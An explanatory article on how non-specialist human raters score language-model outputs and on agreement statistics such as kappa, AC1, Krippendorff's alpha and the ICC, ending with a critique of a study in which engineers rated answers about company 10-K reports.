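# Non-specialist raters in language model evaluation: agreement, rubric calibration and bias from missing expertise

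## How people score model outputs, and who they are

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. In a human evaluation, people read a sample of that text and score it. Papers call these people annotators, evaluators or raters, usually interchangeably. Researchers still use them because a long answer has no single correct wording. A program can easily check a multiple-choice answer, but four paragraphs on why a company's profit margin shrank are much harder to score automatically.

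Many raters have no professional training in the subject of the answers they score. An engineer may score answers about company reports, or a computer science student may score answers about medicine. The usefulness of their scores depends on what mistakes they make and how combining the scores affects those mistakes.

### From a sample of outputs to a result

Researchers start by choosing questions, collecting each model's answers and drawing a sample small enough for people to read. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 computational-linguistics conference papers in which people judged long model-written texts. The median sample was 170 outputs, with a range of 10 to 23,040. No research team reported calculating beforehand how many outputs it would need to detect a difference between models.

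Next the researchers settle on criteria. A criterion is one quality that raters score, and the choice varies with the task: coherence for stories, informativeness and faithfulness for summaries, correctness and relevance for question answering. Three criteria matter most when the subject is a specialized one:

- Faithfulness is whether the text that the model received supports a statement.
- Factual accuracy is whether a statement is true of the world, which the received text may not settle.
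- Relevance is how far an answer addresses the question that the user asked.

An output can easily meet one of the criteria of faithfulness, factual accuracy and relevance while failing another. Suppose a model reads a company's annual report and correctly repeats its revenue figure of $4.1 billion. If the company later corrects the figure to $3.8 billion, the answer is faithful to the report but factually wrong. If the model adds a true remark about a competitor that appears nowhere in the report, that remark is accurate but unfaithful, and quite possibly irrelevant.

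The researchers then write a rubric, meaning instructions that say what earns which score. In *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark on drawing conclusions from medical studies, raters compare a model's conclusion with a reference on a scale from 0 ("No Similarity") to 5 ("Excellent Similarity"). Other designs ask for a yes or no, or for the better of two answers; Mei and colleagues found all of these formats in common use. A bad rubric can make raters much less accurate. For *RubricBench* (2026), two raters picked the better response in 100 pairs. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by a language model, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

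Calibration means training raters on shared examples so that they all use the rubric in the same way. The *MedMeta* raters, for instance, first studied examples that came with the correct score and a highlighted justification. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) recruited raters by giving a pilot test to competing teams from hired annotation firms, four for one domain and five for another, and keeping the most accurate team in each.

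*ShiJianBench* (2026), which tests models as investment advisors, used a fuller procedure. The researchers drafted a guideline with criteria, scales and example answers, and domain experts audited and revised it. Two raters then independently labelled a pilot set. The researchers reviewed the disagreements, refined the guideline and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable before starting the large-scale labelling. Domain experts decided the cases where the two raters still disagreed. As a final check, two new raters who had not helped write the guideline applied it to 30 randomly chosen episodes.

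Published accounts are rarely this detailed. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. Papers mentioned any training of the raters for 18.7% of the tasks and released usable guidelines for 34.1%. These details were missing more often when people evaluated models than when they built datasets. As Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress, raters may have been trained even if a paper doesn't mention it, but the reader can't tell.

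Each rater works alone, because if raters could see one another's scores, their agreement would partly reflect copying. It also helps to hide which model wrote each answer, as the *MedMeta* interface did. The researchers then combine the scores. If three raters give an answer 3, 4 and 5 points, the answer gets 4, and the model's result is the average over all its sampled answers. The median number of raters in the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed was three. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well models write, averaged the scores of two raters for each text. One rater read all nine texts that answered the same instruction, so a harsh rater would have lowered the scores of all nine. Among the papers that describe how they settle disagreements, 38% take a majority vote, 24% average the scores and 17% have the raters talk until they reach a consensus.

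### What the scores are for

The oldest use of these scores is to compare models. If model A averages 3.9 and model B averages 3.6, researchers conclude that A is better. By 2026, two other uses had become at least as important.

People also score outputs to check LLM judges, which are language models used to score other models' outputs. A judge can score thousands of answers overnight, but someone has to establish that its scores are meaningful, usually by comparing them with human scores. *ShiJianBench* assembled 300 episodes with expert-settled labels and reworded the judge's prompt to bring its verdicts into line with them. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand used LLM judges. In a larger automated count, the share of papers in which people and an LLM judge scored the same criterion rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 at one major conference, then fell to 12% in 2025.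 The direction after 2024 is unclear. When researchers tune a judge to human scores, it can learn the raters' mistakes as well as their good judgment and apply both to far more outputs than a human panel could score.

Developers also use ratings to train language models. Raters choose the better of two answers, developers train a second model to predict such choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. If the raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one, the language model learns to favor confident wrong answers too. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, class both choosing between answers and scoring against a rubric as evaluation.

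One small project can use scores in all three ways. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for twelve weeks while it built a chatbot that advises instructors on teaching. The team used scores to compare its chatbot with a standard GPT model, adjusted its LLM judge until its rankings came closer to people's, and looked for criteria with low scores to decide what to change in the chatbot's model.

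### Who the raters are

Crowd workers do small paid tasks on an online platform. Researchers may screen them for attention or past performance, but typically not for knowledge of a particular subject. Technically trained raters are engineers, programmers or NLP researchers, often the people running the study or their colleagues. Domain experts, such as accountants and analysts for company reports or physicians for medical answers, work in the subject of the output or have trained in it professionally. The standard for counting as a domain expert can be fairly low. The 46 contractors in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded, and earned $35 an hour.

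Technically trained raters are non-specialists, just as crowd workers are, when they score answers outside their field. The two *RubricBench* raters qualified through earlier experience with NLP evaluation. Such people probably read instructions closely and know how language models tend to fail. But if an answer praises a company for rising profits, an accountant will ask whether the rise came from the business or from the one-time sale of an office building. A software engineer may not know to ask this, since a computer science degree doesn't teach it.

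The word "expert" in a paper does not settle which kind of rater did the work. Of the papers in the review by Mei and colleagues that described their raters at all, 50% had recruited domain experts, but that is the papers' own description; 31% had recruited students, and in 13% the authors did the rating. *RAVEL* had 36 "experts in writing", seven of whom had majored in engineering fields, computer science among them. (They may write very well. The label alone does not show it.)

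Kunilovskaya and colleagues had the same difficulty when coding raters' expertise from published descriptions. Two people coding the same paper independently agreed on the level of expertise in only 52% of cases, one of the lowest figures for any of their categories. Their coding rules also include rating relevance among the tasks that need only common language sense. That seems right for news headlines, but it is much less obvious for an answer about a bank's capital reserves, where the rater has to know what information an investor would need.

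Researchers often use non-specialists because experts cost more and have other things to do. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects, and seven described limits of money or time that kept them from using experts regularly. In the chatbot project, the team did ask teaching experts to rate conversations. The experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating with a reason. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over. They thought that several workshops with the experts had given them a fair idea of how an expert would apply the criteria, although one developer had said, "We are not experts in this domain". Szymanski and colleagues do not report testing whether the developers were right. They may have been, but a developer who knows the wording of a criterion can still miss bad advice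 that a teaching consultant would spot.

### Two properties of a score, two sorts of error

Whether this substitution does harm depends on how it affects reliability and validity, which measurement theory treats as separate properties. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel ratings of the same outputs agree. Validity is how far ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. Harvey and colleagues define the two more simply as whether a measurement can be repeated and whether it is correct.

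Take a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms low. A person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it ten times and reads 68 every time. The scale is perfectly reliable, and every reading is wrong. The missing two kilograms are a systematic error, or bias: an error that recurs in the same direction. Now suppose the reading also wobbles by a few hundred grams depending on where the person puts their feet. The wobble is random error, which varies unpredictably from one reading to the next. In symbols,

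$$\text{reading} = \text{true weight} + \text{systematic error} + \text{random error}.$$

Averaging many readings shrinks the last term, because the high and low readings cancel, but it doesn't change the middle term. The average of a hundred readings is therefore a very precise 68 that still includes the middle term.

Raters make both random and systematic errors. A tired rater who gives a 3 to an answer they would have given a 4 in the morning adds random error. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) provides a clear example of systematic error. Crowd workers and experts rated the same messages on 21 components of empathy, and the crowd's average was higher than the experts' on 18 of them. With random error alone, the crowd's average should be above the experts' about as often as below. The researchers suggest that the crowd workers, who had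 no training in theories of empathic communication, gave credit for what a writer seemed to intend rather than for what the message expressed. The experts' standard for empathy is open to dispute, but if it is the right one, hiring more crowd workers would have reduced the random error in their average and left it inflated.

Inconsistency is also easier to notice than bias. The blogger Collins illustrates this with a scale. People who don't know their own weight can discover that a scale is erratic by getting on and off it, but they can hardly tell whether it is biased. Agreement statistics, which measure how consistently raters score the same outputs, similarly detect inconsistency rather than bias. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that low agreement can point to vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. High agreement is harder to interpret when the raters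 all lack the same piece of knowledge, because they may all have made the same mistake.

Even a careful procedure can miss such a mistake. In the *ShiJianBench* procedure, domain experts settled the cases on which the two raters disagreed. If both raters made the same error, the experts would not have received the case through that step, because the raters agreed. For answers about company accounts or any other specialist subject, the question is therefore which errors calibration and agreement statistics remove when raters lack the subject knowledge.

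## How agreement between raters is calculated

An agreement statistic is calculated from a table with one row for each output, one column for each rater and a score in each cell. Formulas differ in what counts as a disagreement and in how much agreement they attribute to chance, so the same table can give 0.89 under one formula and −0.05 under another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters gave the same label:

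$$P_o = \frac{\text{outputs with the same label from both raters}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

Percent agreement is easy to understand, and James considers it a useful baseline. But if two raters call almost every answer accurate, their percent agreement will be high even if neither has read the answers.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

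$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ is the share of outputs that the first rater put in category $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the same share for the second rater. $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if their agreement equals $P_e$, and negative if it is lower.

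Kappa suits studies where the same two raters label every output and the categories have no order. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity*, a paper on evaluating AI agents, that kappa's correction for chance agreement assumes two fixed raters. If a project draws its raters from a changing pool, the result has no clear meaning.

Suppose two raters label 100 answers about company reports as accurate or inaccurate and agree on 90 of them. This could happen in a balanced or a skewed way:

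| | Balanced | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Both say accurate | 45 | 90 |
| Both say inaccurate | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first rater says accurate | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says accurate | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the balanced case, each rater calls 50 answers accurate. Chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$, and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.80$. In the skewed case, each rater calls 95 answers accurate. Raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the answers. The actual raters agreed on 90%, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905) \approx -0.05$.

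A kappa below zero looks absurd next to 90% agreement, and statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat it as a bias in the statistic. That seems a little harsh, because in the skewed case each rater marked five answers inaccurate and they never picked the same one. If the purpose is to find inaccurate answers, these ratings are no evidence that the raters can do it. The more serious problem is that kappa here depends on very few answers. If two of the 90 agreements had been on "inaccurate", with the ten disagreements unchanged, kappa would have been 0.23. Skewed tables are likely when the models are good, because most of their answers are accurate.

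### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different chance term. According to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet objected that chance agreement in kappa can take any value from 0 to 1, although it should never exceed 0.5. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but with

$$P_e = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \pi_q(1-\pi_q),$$

where $Q$ is the number of categories and $\pi_q$ is the share of all ratings in category $q$. The idea is that luck plays a part only when a rater guesses, and that raters who use one label almost all the time are probably guessing rarely. In the skewed case $P_e$ is $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$, far below kappa's 0.905, and AC1 is $(0.90 - 0.095)/(1 - 0.095) \approx 0.89$. In the balanced case both chance terms are 0.50, so AC1 and kappa are equal. The formula also works for larger panels: *Intra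 and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* applies it to three readers of medical scans.

The gap is often smaller with real ratings. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* analyzes personality-disorder interviews in which four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of schizoid personality disorder diagnoses. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000.

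AC1 can also mislead, because it can be high even when raters ignore the answers. If two raters each mark a random five out of 100 answers as inaccurate, they will agree on 90.5 answers on average, and their AC1 will be about 0.90. Non-specialists who call nearly everything accurate because they cannot recognize an accounting error would also get a high AC1. For skewed labels, the four counts in the table above are more informative than either coefficient alone.

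### More than two raters, and scores with an order

Fleiss' kappa extends the method to three or more raters. For output $i$, it measures the share of rater pairs that agree:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1), \qquad \kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1-P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_c^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of raters per output, $n_{ic}$ is how many of them chose category $c$ for output $i$, $\bar P$ is the average of $P_i$ over all outputs, and $p_c$ is the share of all ratings in category $c$. If three raters split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees and $P_i$ is 1/3. Different people may rate different outputs, but each output needs the same number of ratings.

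Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas are both meant for categories without an order. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 lowers them as much as a 1 against a 5. For two fixed raters and an ordered scale, weighted kappa solves this:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{c,k} w_{ck}\,O_{ck}}{\sum_{c,k} w_{ck}\,E_{ck}}$$

$O_{ck}$ is the observed share of outputs that got score $c$ from the first rater and $k$ from the second, and $E_{ck}$ is the share expected by chance. The weight $w_{ck}$ is proportional to either the distance between the two scores or the square of that distance.

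Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of these coefficients. It works for any number of raters, for ordered and unordered scales, and for tables with missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same output. (Outputs with more ratings count for more.) The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole table, whichever outputs they belong to. For unordered categories the distance is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. For ordered scores $c < k$ the usual choice is

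$$\delta^2_{ck} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $n_g$ is how often the score $g$ occurs in the table. Two scores are therefore far apart if many ratings lie between them.

Suppose two raters score four answers. The first gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Across the eight ratings, the scores 1 and 5 occur once each, and 2, 3 and 4 occur twice each. The squared distance between a 2 and a 3 is $(4 - 2)^2 = 4$, and between a 1 and a 5 it is $(8 - 1)^2 = 49$. Averaging over the four pairs of ratings for the same answer gives $D_o = 3.125$, and averaging over all 28 possible pairs gives $D_e = 11.57$, so ordinal alpha is 0.73. With the unordered distance, alpha is −0.12 because the raters never gave an answer the same score, even though they ranked the answers in the same order.

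Skew also affects alpha, which is about −0.05 in the skewed example with 100 answers, as kappa is. When two raters label everything with unordered categories, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although James describes the two as mathematically equivalent. Alpha pools both raters' labels before estimating chance agreement, whereas kappa keeps them separate. If one rater calls 60 of 100 answers accurate, the other calls 30 accurate, and they agree on 60 answers, kappa is 0.26 and alpha is 0.20.

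### The intraclass correlation: agreement or consistency

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* starts from a model of the score that output $i$ gets from rater $j$:

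$$Y_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

$\mu$ is the overall average and $s_i$ is how far the scores of output $i$ tend to lie above or below it. $r_j$ is the rater's severity, meaning a tendency to score lower or higher than other raters on everything. $e_{ij}$ is what remains, including a rater's particular liking for one output. Each of the three terms has a variance, and two versions of the ICC combine these variances differently:

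$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, which is whether raters give the same scores, while ICC(3,1) measures consistency, which is whether their scores rise and fall together. The formulas differ only in whether they include the severity variance $\sigma_r^2$. Some papers write ICC(A,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency.

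To estimate the variances for $n$ outputs and $k$ raters, a researcher calculates three mean squares. $MS_s$ is $k$ times the variance of the outputs' average scores, $MS_r$ is $n$ times the variance of the raters' average scores, and $MS_e$ measures the variation left after removing both. Then

$$\sigma_e^2 \approx MS_e, \qquad \sigma_s^2 \approx \frac{MS_s - MS_e}{k}, \qquad \sigma_r^2 \approx \frac{MS_r - MS_e}{n}.$$

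For the two raters who were always one point apart, this gives $\sigma_s^2 = 1.67$, $\sigma_r^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0$. ICC(3,1) is 1, the maximum, and ICC(2,1) is 0.77.

ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) both require every rater to score every output. ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, so it suits studies that aim to generalize to similar raters. ICC(3,1) applies only to the raters in the study. If each output has a different set of raters, researchers use ICC(1,1), which combines differences in rater severity with the remaining error. *Intraclass correlation* shows that ICC(1,1) and ICC(2,1) tend toward the same value when raters barely differ in severity.

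Consistency may be enough to compare models if every rater scores all of them, because a harsh rater then lowers every model's average by the same amount. Absolute agreement is needed if an answer must score 4 to pass, or if different raters score different models.

Consistency and absolute agreement can differ widely. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with three human experts who had psychiatric training. Each scored replies to 1,000 conversations about mental health, and the researchers averaged the scores for each model that wrote the replies. When GPT-4o judged empathy, its consistency with the experts was 0.835, but its absolute agreement was only 0.288. It ranked the models much as the experts did, but its average score was 4.78 and the experts' was 3.96. Even the consistency estimate is uncertain because there were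 only nine models to rank, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

### One rater or the average of several

The formulas so far describe a single rater's scores. Averaging over $k$ raters per output divides the error variances by $k$:

$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + (\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2)/k}, \qquad \text{ICC}(3,k) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}$$

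The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly from the single-rater value $R_1$:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

Suppose $\sigma_s^2$ is 0.6 and the two other variances are 0.3 each. A single rater has an ICC(2,1) of 0.50 and an ICC(3,1) of 0.67. For the average of four raters, ICC(2,4) is 0.80 and ICC(3,4) is 0.89. A paper could report any of these four values, all from the same ratings, as "the ICC". The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so it counts an error that all raters make on the same output as a difference between outputs.

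The coefficients can differ widely in practice, as Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*. They built an AI system that searches data from devices such as smartwatches for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease. Fifteen domain experts scored research manuscripts by this system and its competitors from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. In the sessions where each reviewer scored the same three systems, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.443, but ICC(3,k) was 0.888.

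Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in severity, meaning that the reviewers used the scale differently but agreed on which systems were better. This probably explains part of the gap, but some would appear even if all reviewers were equally severe, because alpha describes individual ratings and ICC(3,k) describes the average of a whole panel. The average rank correlation between two individual reviewers was 0.646, which also suggests that individuals agreed on the order much less closely than 0.888 implies.

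A second panel in the same study makes it possible to separate the two causes. Twelve physicians and physicians in training rated 17 candidate biomarkers on seven qualities, and for this panel Kim and colleagues also report the single-rater ICC. Three of the seven qualities were:

| Quality | Alpha | ICC(3,1) | ICC(3,12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Validity of the association | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
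| Confidence to act on it | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

Moving from alpha to ICC(3,1) removes the effect of differences in rater severity and adds between 0.02 and 0.10 across the seven qualities. This comparison is slightly rough because alpha uses ordinal distances and the ICC uses the scores themselves. Moving from one rater to the average of twelve adds between 0.32 and 0.51, so most of the gap in this panel comes from averaging. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the last column almost exactly: for confidence to act, $12 \times 0.36/(1 + 11 \times 0.36) = 0.87$.

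Kim and colleagues use the panel's average as their unit of analysis, so the averaged ICC is the right one for their conclusions. It would be misleading in a study with only two or three raters. The median panel in the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed had three raters. If the single-rater ICC is 0.36, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.63, and reaching 0.80 would take eight raters.

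Averaging also does little to make ratings reliable when a small panel barely agrees. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), three psychology students rated six properties of questionnaire items. On five, alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, and ICC(3,3), which measures the reliability of the three raters' average, ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. On the sixth, whether an item depends on specifically human circumstances, alpha was 0.098 and ICC(3,3) was only 0.361.

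### Thresholds

Researchers often describe these numbers with words such as "moderate" or "excellent". Landis and Koch published the best-known bands for kappa in 1977, and Krippendorff proposed two cut-offs for alpha. The ICC has two competing sets of bands, one from Cicchetti and Sparrow and one from Koo and Li.

| Bands | Coefficient | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
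| Krippendorff | Alpha | below 0.667 discard, 0.667–0.80 tentative conclusions only, 0.80 and above reliable |
| Cicchetti and Sparrow | ICC | below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |

These bands are conventions and don't follow from the mathematics. Landis and Koch set theirs by judgment and offered no evidence for them. Caban notes that their scale comes from behavioral science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories, and he wanted researchers to set a higher minimum when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. Caban follows the same principle in proposing an alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide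 whether a system is deployed. The principle is sensible, but the exact numbers are still a matter of choice.

Labels for the same level of agreement also vary. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* gives the Landis and Koch ranges for kappa but calls the top two "good" and "excellent". It also stresses that there is no standard acceptable ICC value. Kim and colleagues call their ICC of 0.888 excellent, using a cut-off of 0.75, but Koo and Li would class it as good. Ranges for one coefficient also do not apply to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1 values. The personality-disorder study did this when it called a kappa of 0.565 "moderate" and the matching AC1 of 0.757 "substantial".

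A more fundamental problem with fixed bands is that the coefficients depend on the task as well as the raters. Suppose two raters each pick the correct category 85% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other categories. Kappa is 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.69 with ten. Agreement moves from "moderate" to "substantial" even though the raters are no more accurate. The ICC similarly depends on how much the outputs differ. With $\sigma_e^2$ at 0.3, ICC(3,1) is 0.67 when $\sigma_s^2$ is 0.6, but 0.25 when $\sigma_s^2$ is only 0.1. This is why Koo and Li limit their bands to studies with at least 30 varied outputs and at least three raters.

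Small samples make agreement coefficients more uncertain, and James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient. For example, the twelve physicians' ratings of confidence to act had an alpha of 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.49, which runs from slight to moderate agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

### What papers report

Many papers report no such coefficient. Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, most of them about evaluating AI agents, and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban and three language models independently coded which coefficient each paper reported, and the four sets of codes agreed with an alpha of 0.834.

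The count of 26 could arguably be 31. Caban lists another five papers separately because they reported percent agreement, which does not correct for chance. On the other hand, five of the 55 papers did no rating of their own, and some of the 26 describe benchmarks that a program scores by fixed rules, so there were no raters to compare.

Caban also used a purposive sample, choosing papers to cover particular kinds of practice. One of the nine categories was for benchmarks that used agreement statistics correctly, and another was for those that used them incorrectly. The survey shows that the omission occurs in prominent work, including the first papers on widely used benchmarks, but the 47% figure does not estimate how common the omission is across the field.

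Another 11 papers reported a chance-corrected coefficient that, in Caban's judgment, did not fit the design. Five of these used an unweighted kappa on ordered scores, and four applied an agreement coefficient to repeated runs of a single model, with no second rater. These judgments are less reliable than the count of missing statistics, because the four coders' alpha on whether a paper's statistic suited its design was only 0.536, below both of Krippendorff's cut-offs.

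## A study in which engineers rated answers about company reports

Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had five people with backgrounds in engineering and language processing rate answers about company annual reports. They were not financial analysts, so they were scoring answers outside their field. Mohsin published two coefficients that suit such ratings, ordinal alpha and ICC(2,1), and both were close to zero. The pilot study is small and its text does not always match its tables, but the tables are detailed enough for a reader to recalculate several of the results.

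### Five models, 21 extracts and five raters

Most public companies in the United States must file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mohsin collected the 2022, 2023 and 2024 reports of Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla, 21 in total. The study used only the "Business" section of each report, where the company describes its products and markets, and cut it to between 3,000 and 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 2,500 words. Perplexity and DeepSeek determined this limit because they could take in the least text.

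The five models were GPT-4, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini Pro, Perplexity and DeepSeek-V2. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, so the ranking now matters less than how the raters arrived at it. Each model answered the same ten questions about every extract once, without retries, giving 210 answers per model and 1,050 in total. The prompt required concise, factual answers based only on the extract.

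Five raters then independently scored the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Mohsin calls them expert annotators in the results section, but mentions their engineering and language-processing backgrounds only in the limitations section, which also states that they were not financial analysts. A reader who stopped at the results would probably assume they were finance experts.

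Mohsin adds that reliability measures reduce the bias from the raters' backgrounds but do not remove it. The study does not estimate that bias, so it can't test either claim.

### Agreement about filings and agreement about models

Alpha ranged from −0.071, for the completeness of DeepSeek's answers, to 0.125, for the relevance of GPT's. Five of the 25 values were negative, and all were well below 0.667, Krippendorff's lower cut-off for alpha. ICC(2,1) ranged from −0.079 to 0.119.

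That conclusion is too strong, because Mohsin calculated alpha separately for each model. The alpha for Gemini's conciseness, for example, uses only the scores of Gemini's answers. It measures whether the raters agreed on which filings Gemini handled more concisely, not whether they agreed that Gemini is wordier than DeepSeek. If Gemini was about equally wordy on all 21 filings, alpha would be near zero even with excellent raters, because there would be very little difference for them to agree on.

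The five raters agreed on which models were the most and least concise, even though alpha for conciseness is only between 0.013 and 0.050 for every model. Mohsin reports each rater's average score for each model, and on conciseness all five raters put Gemini last and DeepSeek first, with one rater tying DeepSeek with GPT. If five people ranked five models at random, they would all put the same one last about once in 625 tries.

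An ICC between models makes the contrast clearer. It treats each rater's average for a model as a single score, so that five raters score five "outputs". The right-hand column is a recalculation from the printed averages and does not appear in the paper:

| Criterion | Alpha within one model, lowest to highest | ICC(3,1) between models, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.013 to 0.050 | 0.74 |
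| Relevance | 0.008 to 0.125 | 0.63 |
| Factual accuracy | −0.050 to 0.101 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | −0.071 to 0.077 | 0.50 |
| Clarity | −0.065 to 0.111 | 0.28 |

The gap is partly due to averaging over many filings. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.60 is not meaningful. Still, the raters agreed fairly well on how the models compare on conciseness and rather poorly on how they compare on clarity, neither of which can be seen from the near-zero alphas.

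The low values do make the ratings a poor guide to which filings a model handled poorly, for example whether Gemini did worse on Tesla's report than on Apple's. The highest single-rater ICC in the study is 0.119, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of five such raters has a reliability of only 0.40. For most models and criteria, the reliability is lower still.

Mohsin concludes from the ICCs that differences between raters outweigh differences between the rated items. Across all models and criteria, the harshest rater's average is 3.94 and the most lenient rater's is 4.09 (both recalculated), so the averages don't support this conclusion if it means that some raters were much harsher than others. Most of the disagreement must have another source, such as raters reacting differently to the same filing.

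Mohsin also describes agreement as higher for relevance and factual accuracy than for clarity and completeness, and attributes this to the first two being closer to matters of fact. Recalculated averages over the five models give alphas of 0.08 for relevance, 0.04 for factual accuracy, and 0.02 for both clarity and completeness. These follow the order Mohsin describes, but the differences are tiny. For Gemini, the alpha for factual accuracy is negative, while those for clarity and completeness are positive. These results are weak evidence that engineers find accuracy easier to judge consistently.

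### How many scores the raters gave

Mohsin reports 5,250 human ratings, from five people who each rated 1,050 answers on all five criteria. The table gives 125 averages, one for each combination of the five raters, five criteria and five models. Each should then be an average of 210 scores, but judging from the printed values, it appears to be an average of only 21.

The reasoning follows *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016), which describes a method for checking published averages of whole-number scores. The sum of such scores is a whole number, so the average of $n$ scores must be a multiple of $1/n$. In the paper's example, 28 people answer on a scale from 1 to 7 and the reported average is 5.19. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so 5.19 is impossible.

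An average of 21 scores can have only 21 different endings after the decimal point. Just above 4, for instance, the possible averages are 4.05, 4.10, 4.14 and 4.19. An average of 210 scores can have any two-digit ending, and about a fifth of those endings match a multiple of 1/21. If each average came from 210 scores, about 26 of the 125 averages would therefore match by chance, but 122 do.

The three exceptions, 4.21, 3.45 and 4.21, also fit this explanation, because they are possible averages of 19, 20 and 19 scores respectively. Mohsin states that raters could leave evaluations incomplete, so a few missing scores are to be expected.

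All 125 averages are possible with 210 scores, so the pattern does not show that any of them is wrong. It does suggest that each rater gave one score per filing for each criterion, covering all ten answers together. The pattern would also fit if each rater scored only one of the ten answers, and the table does not show which happened. In both cases there would be about 525 ratings rather than 5,250.

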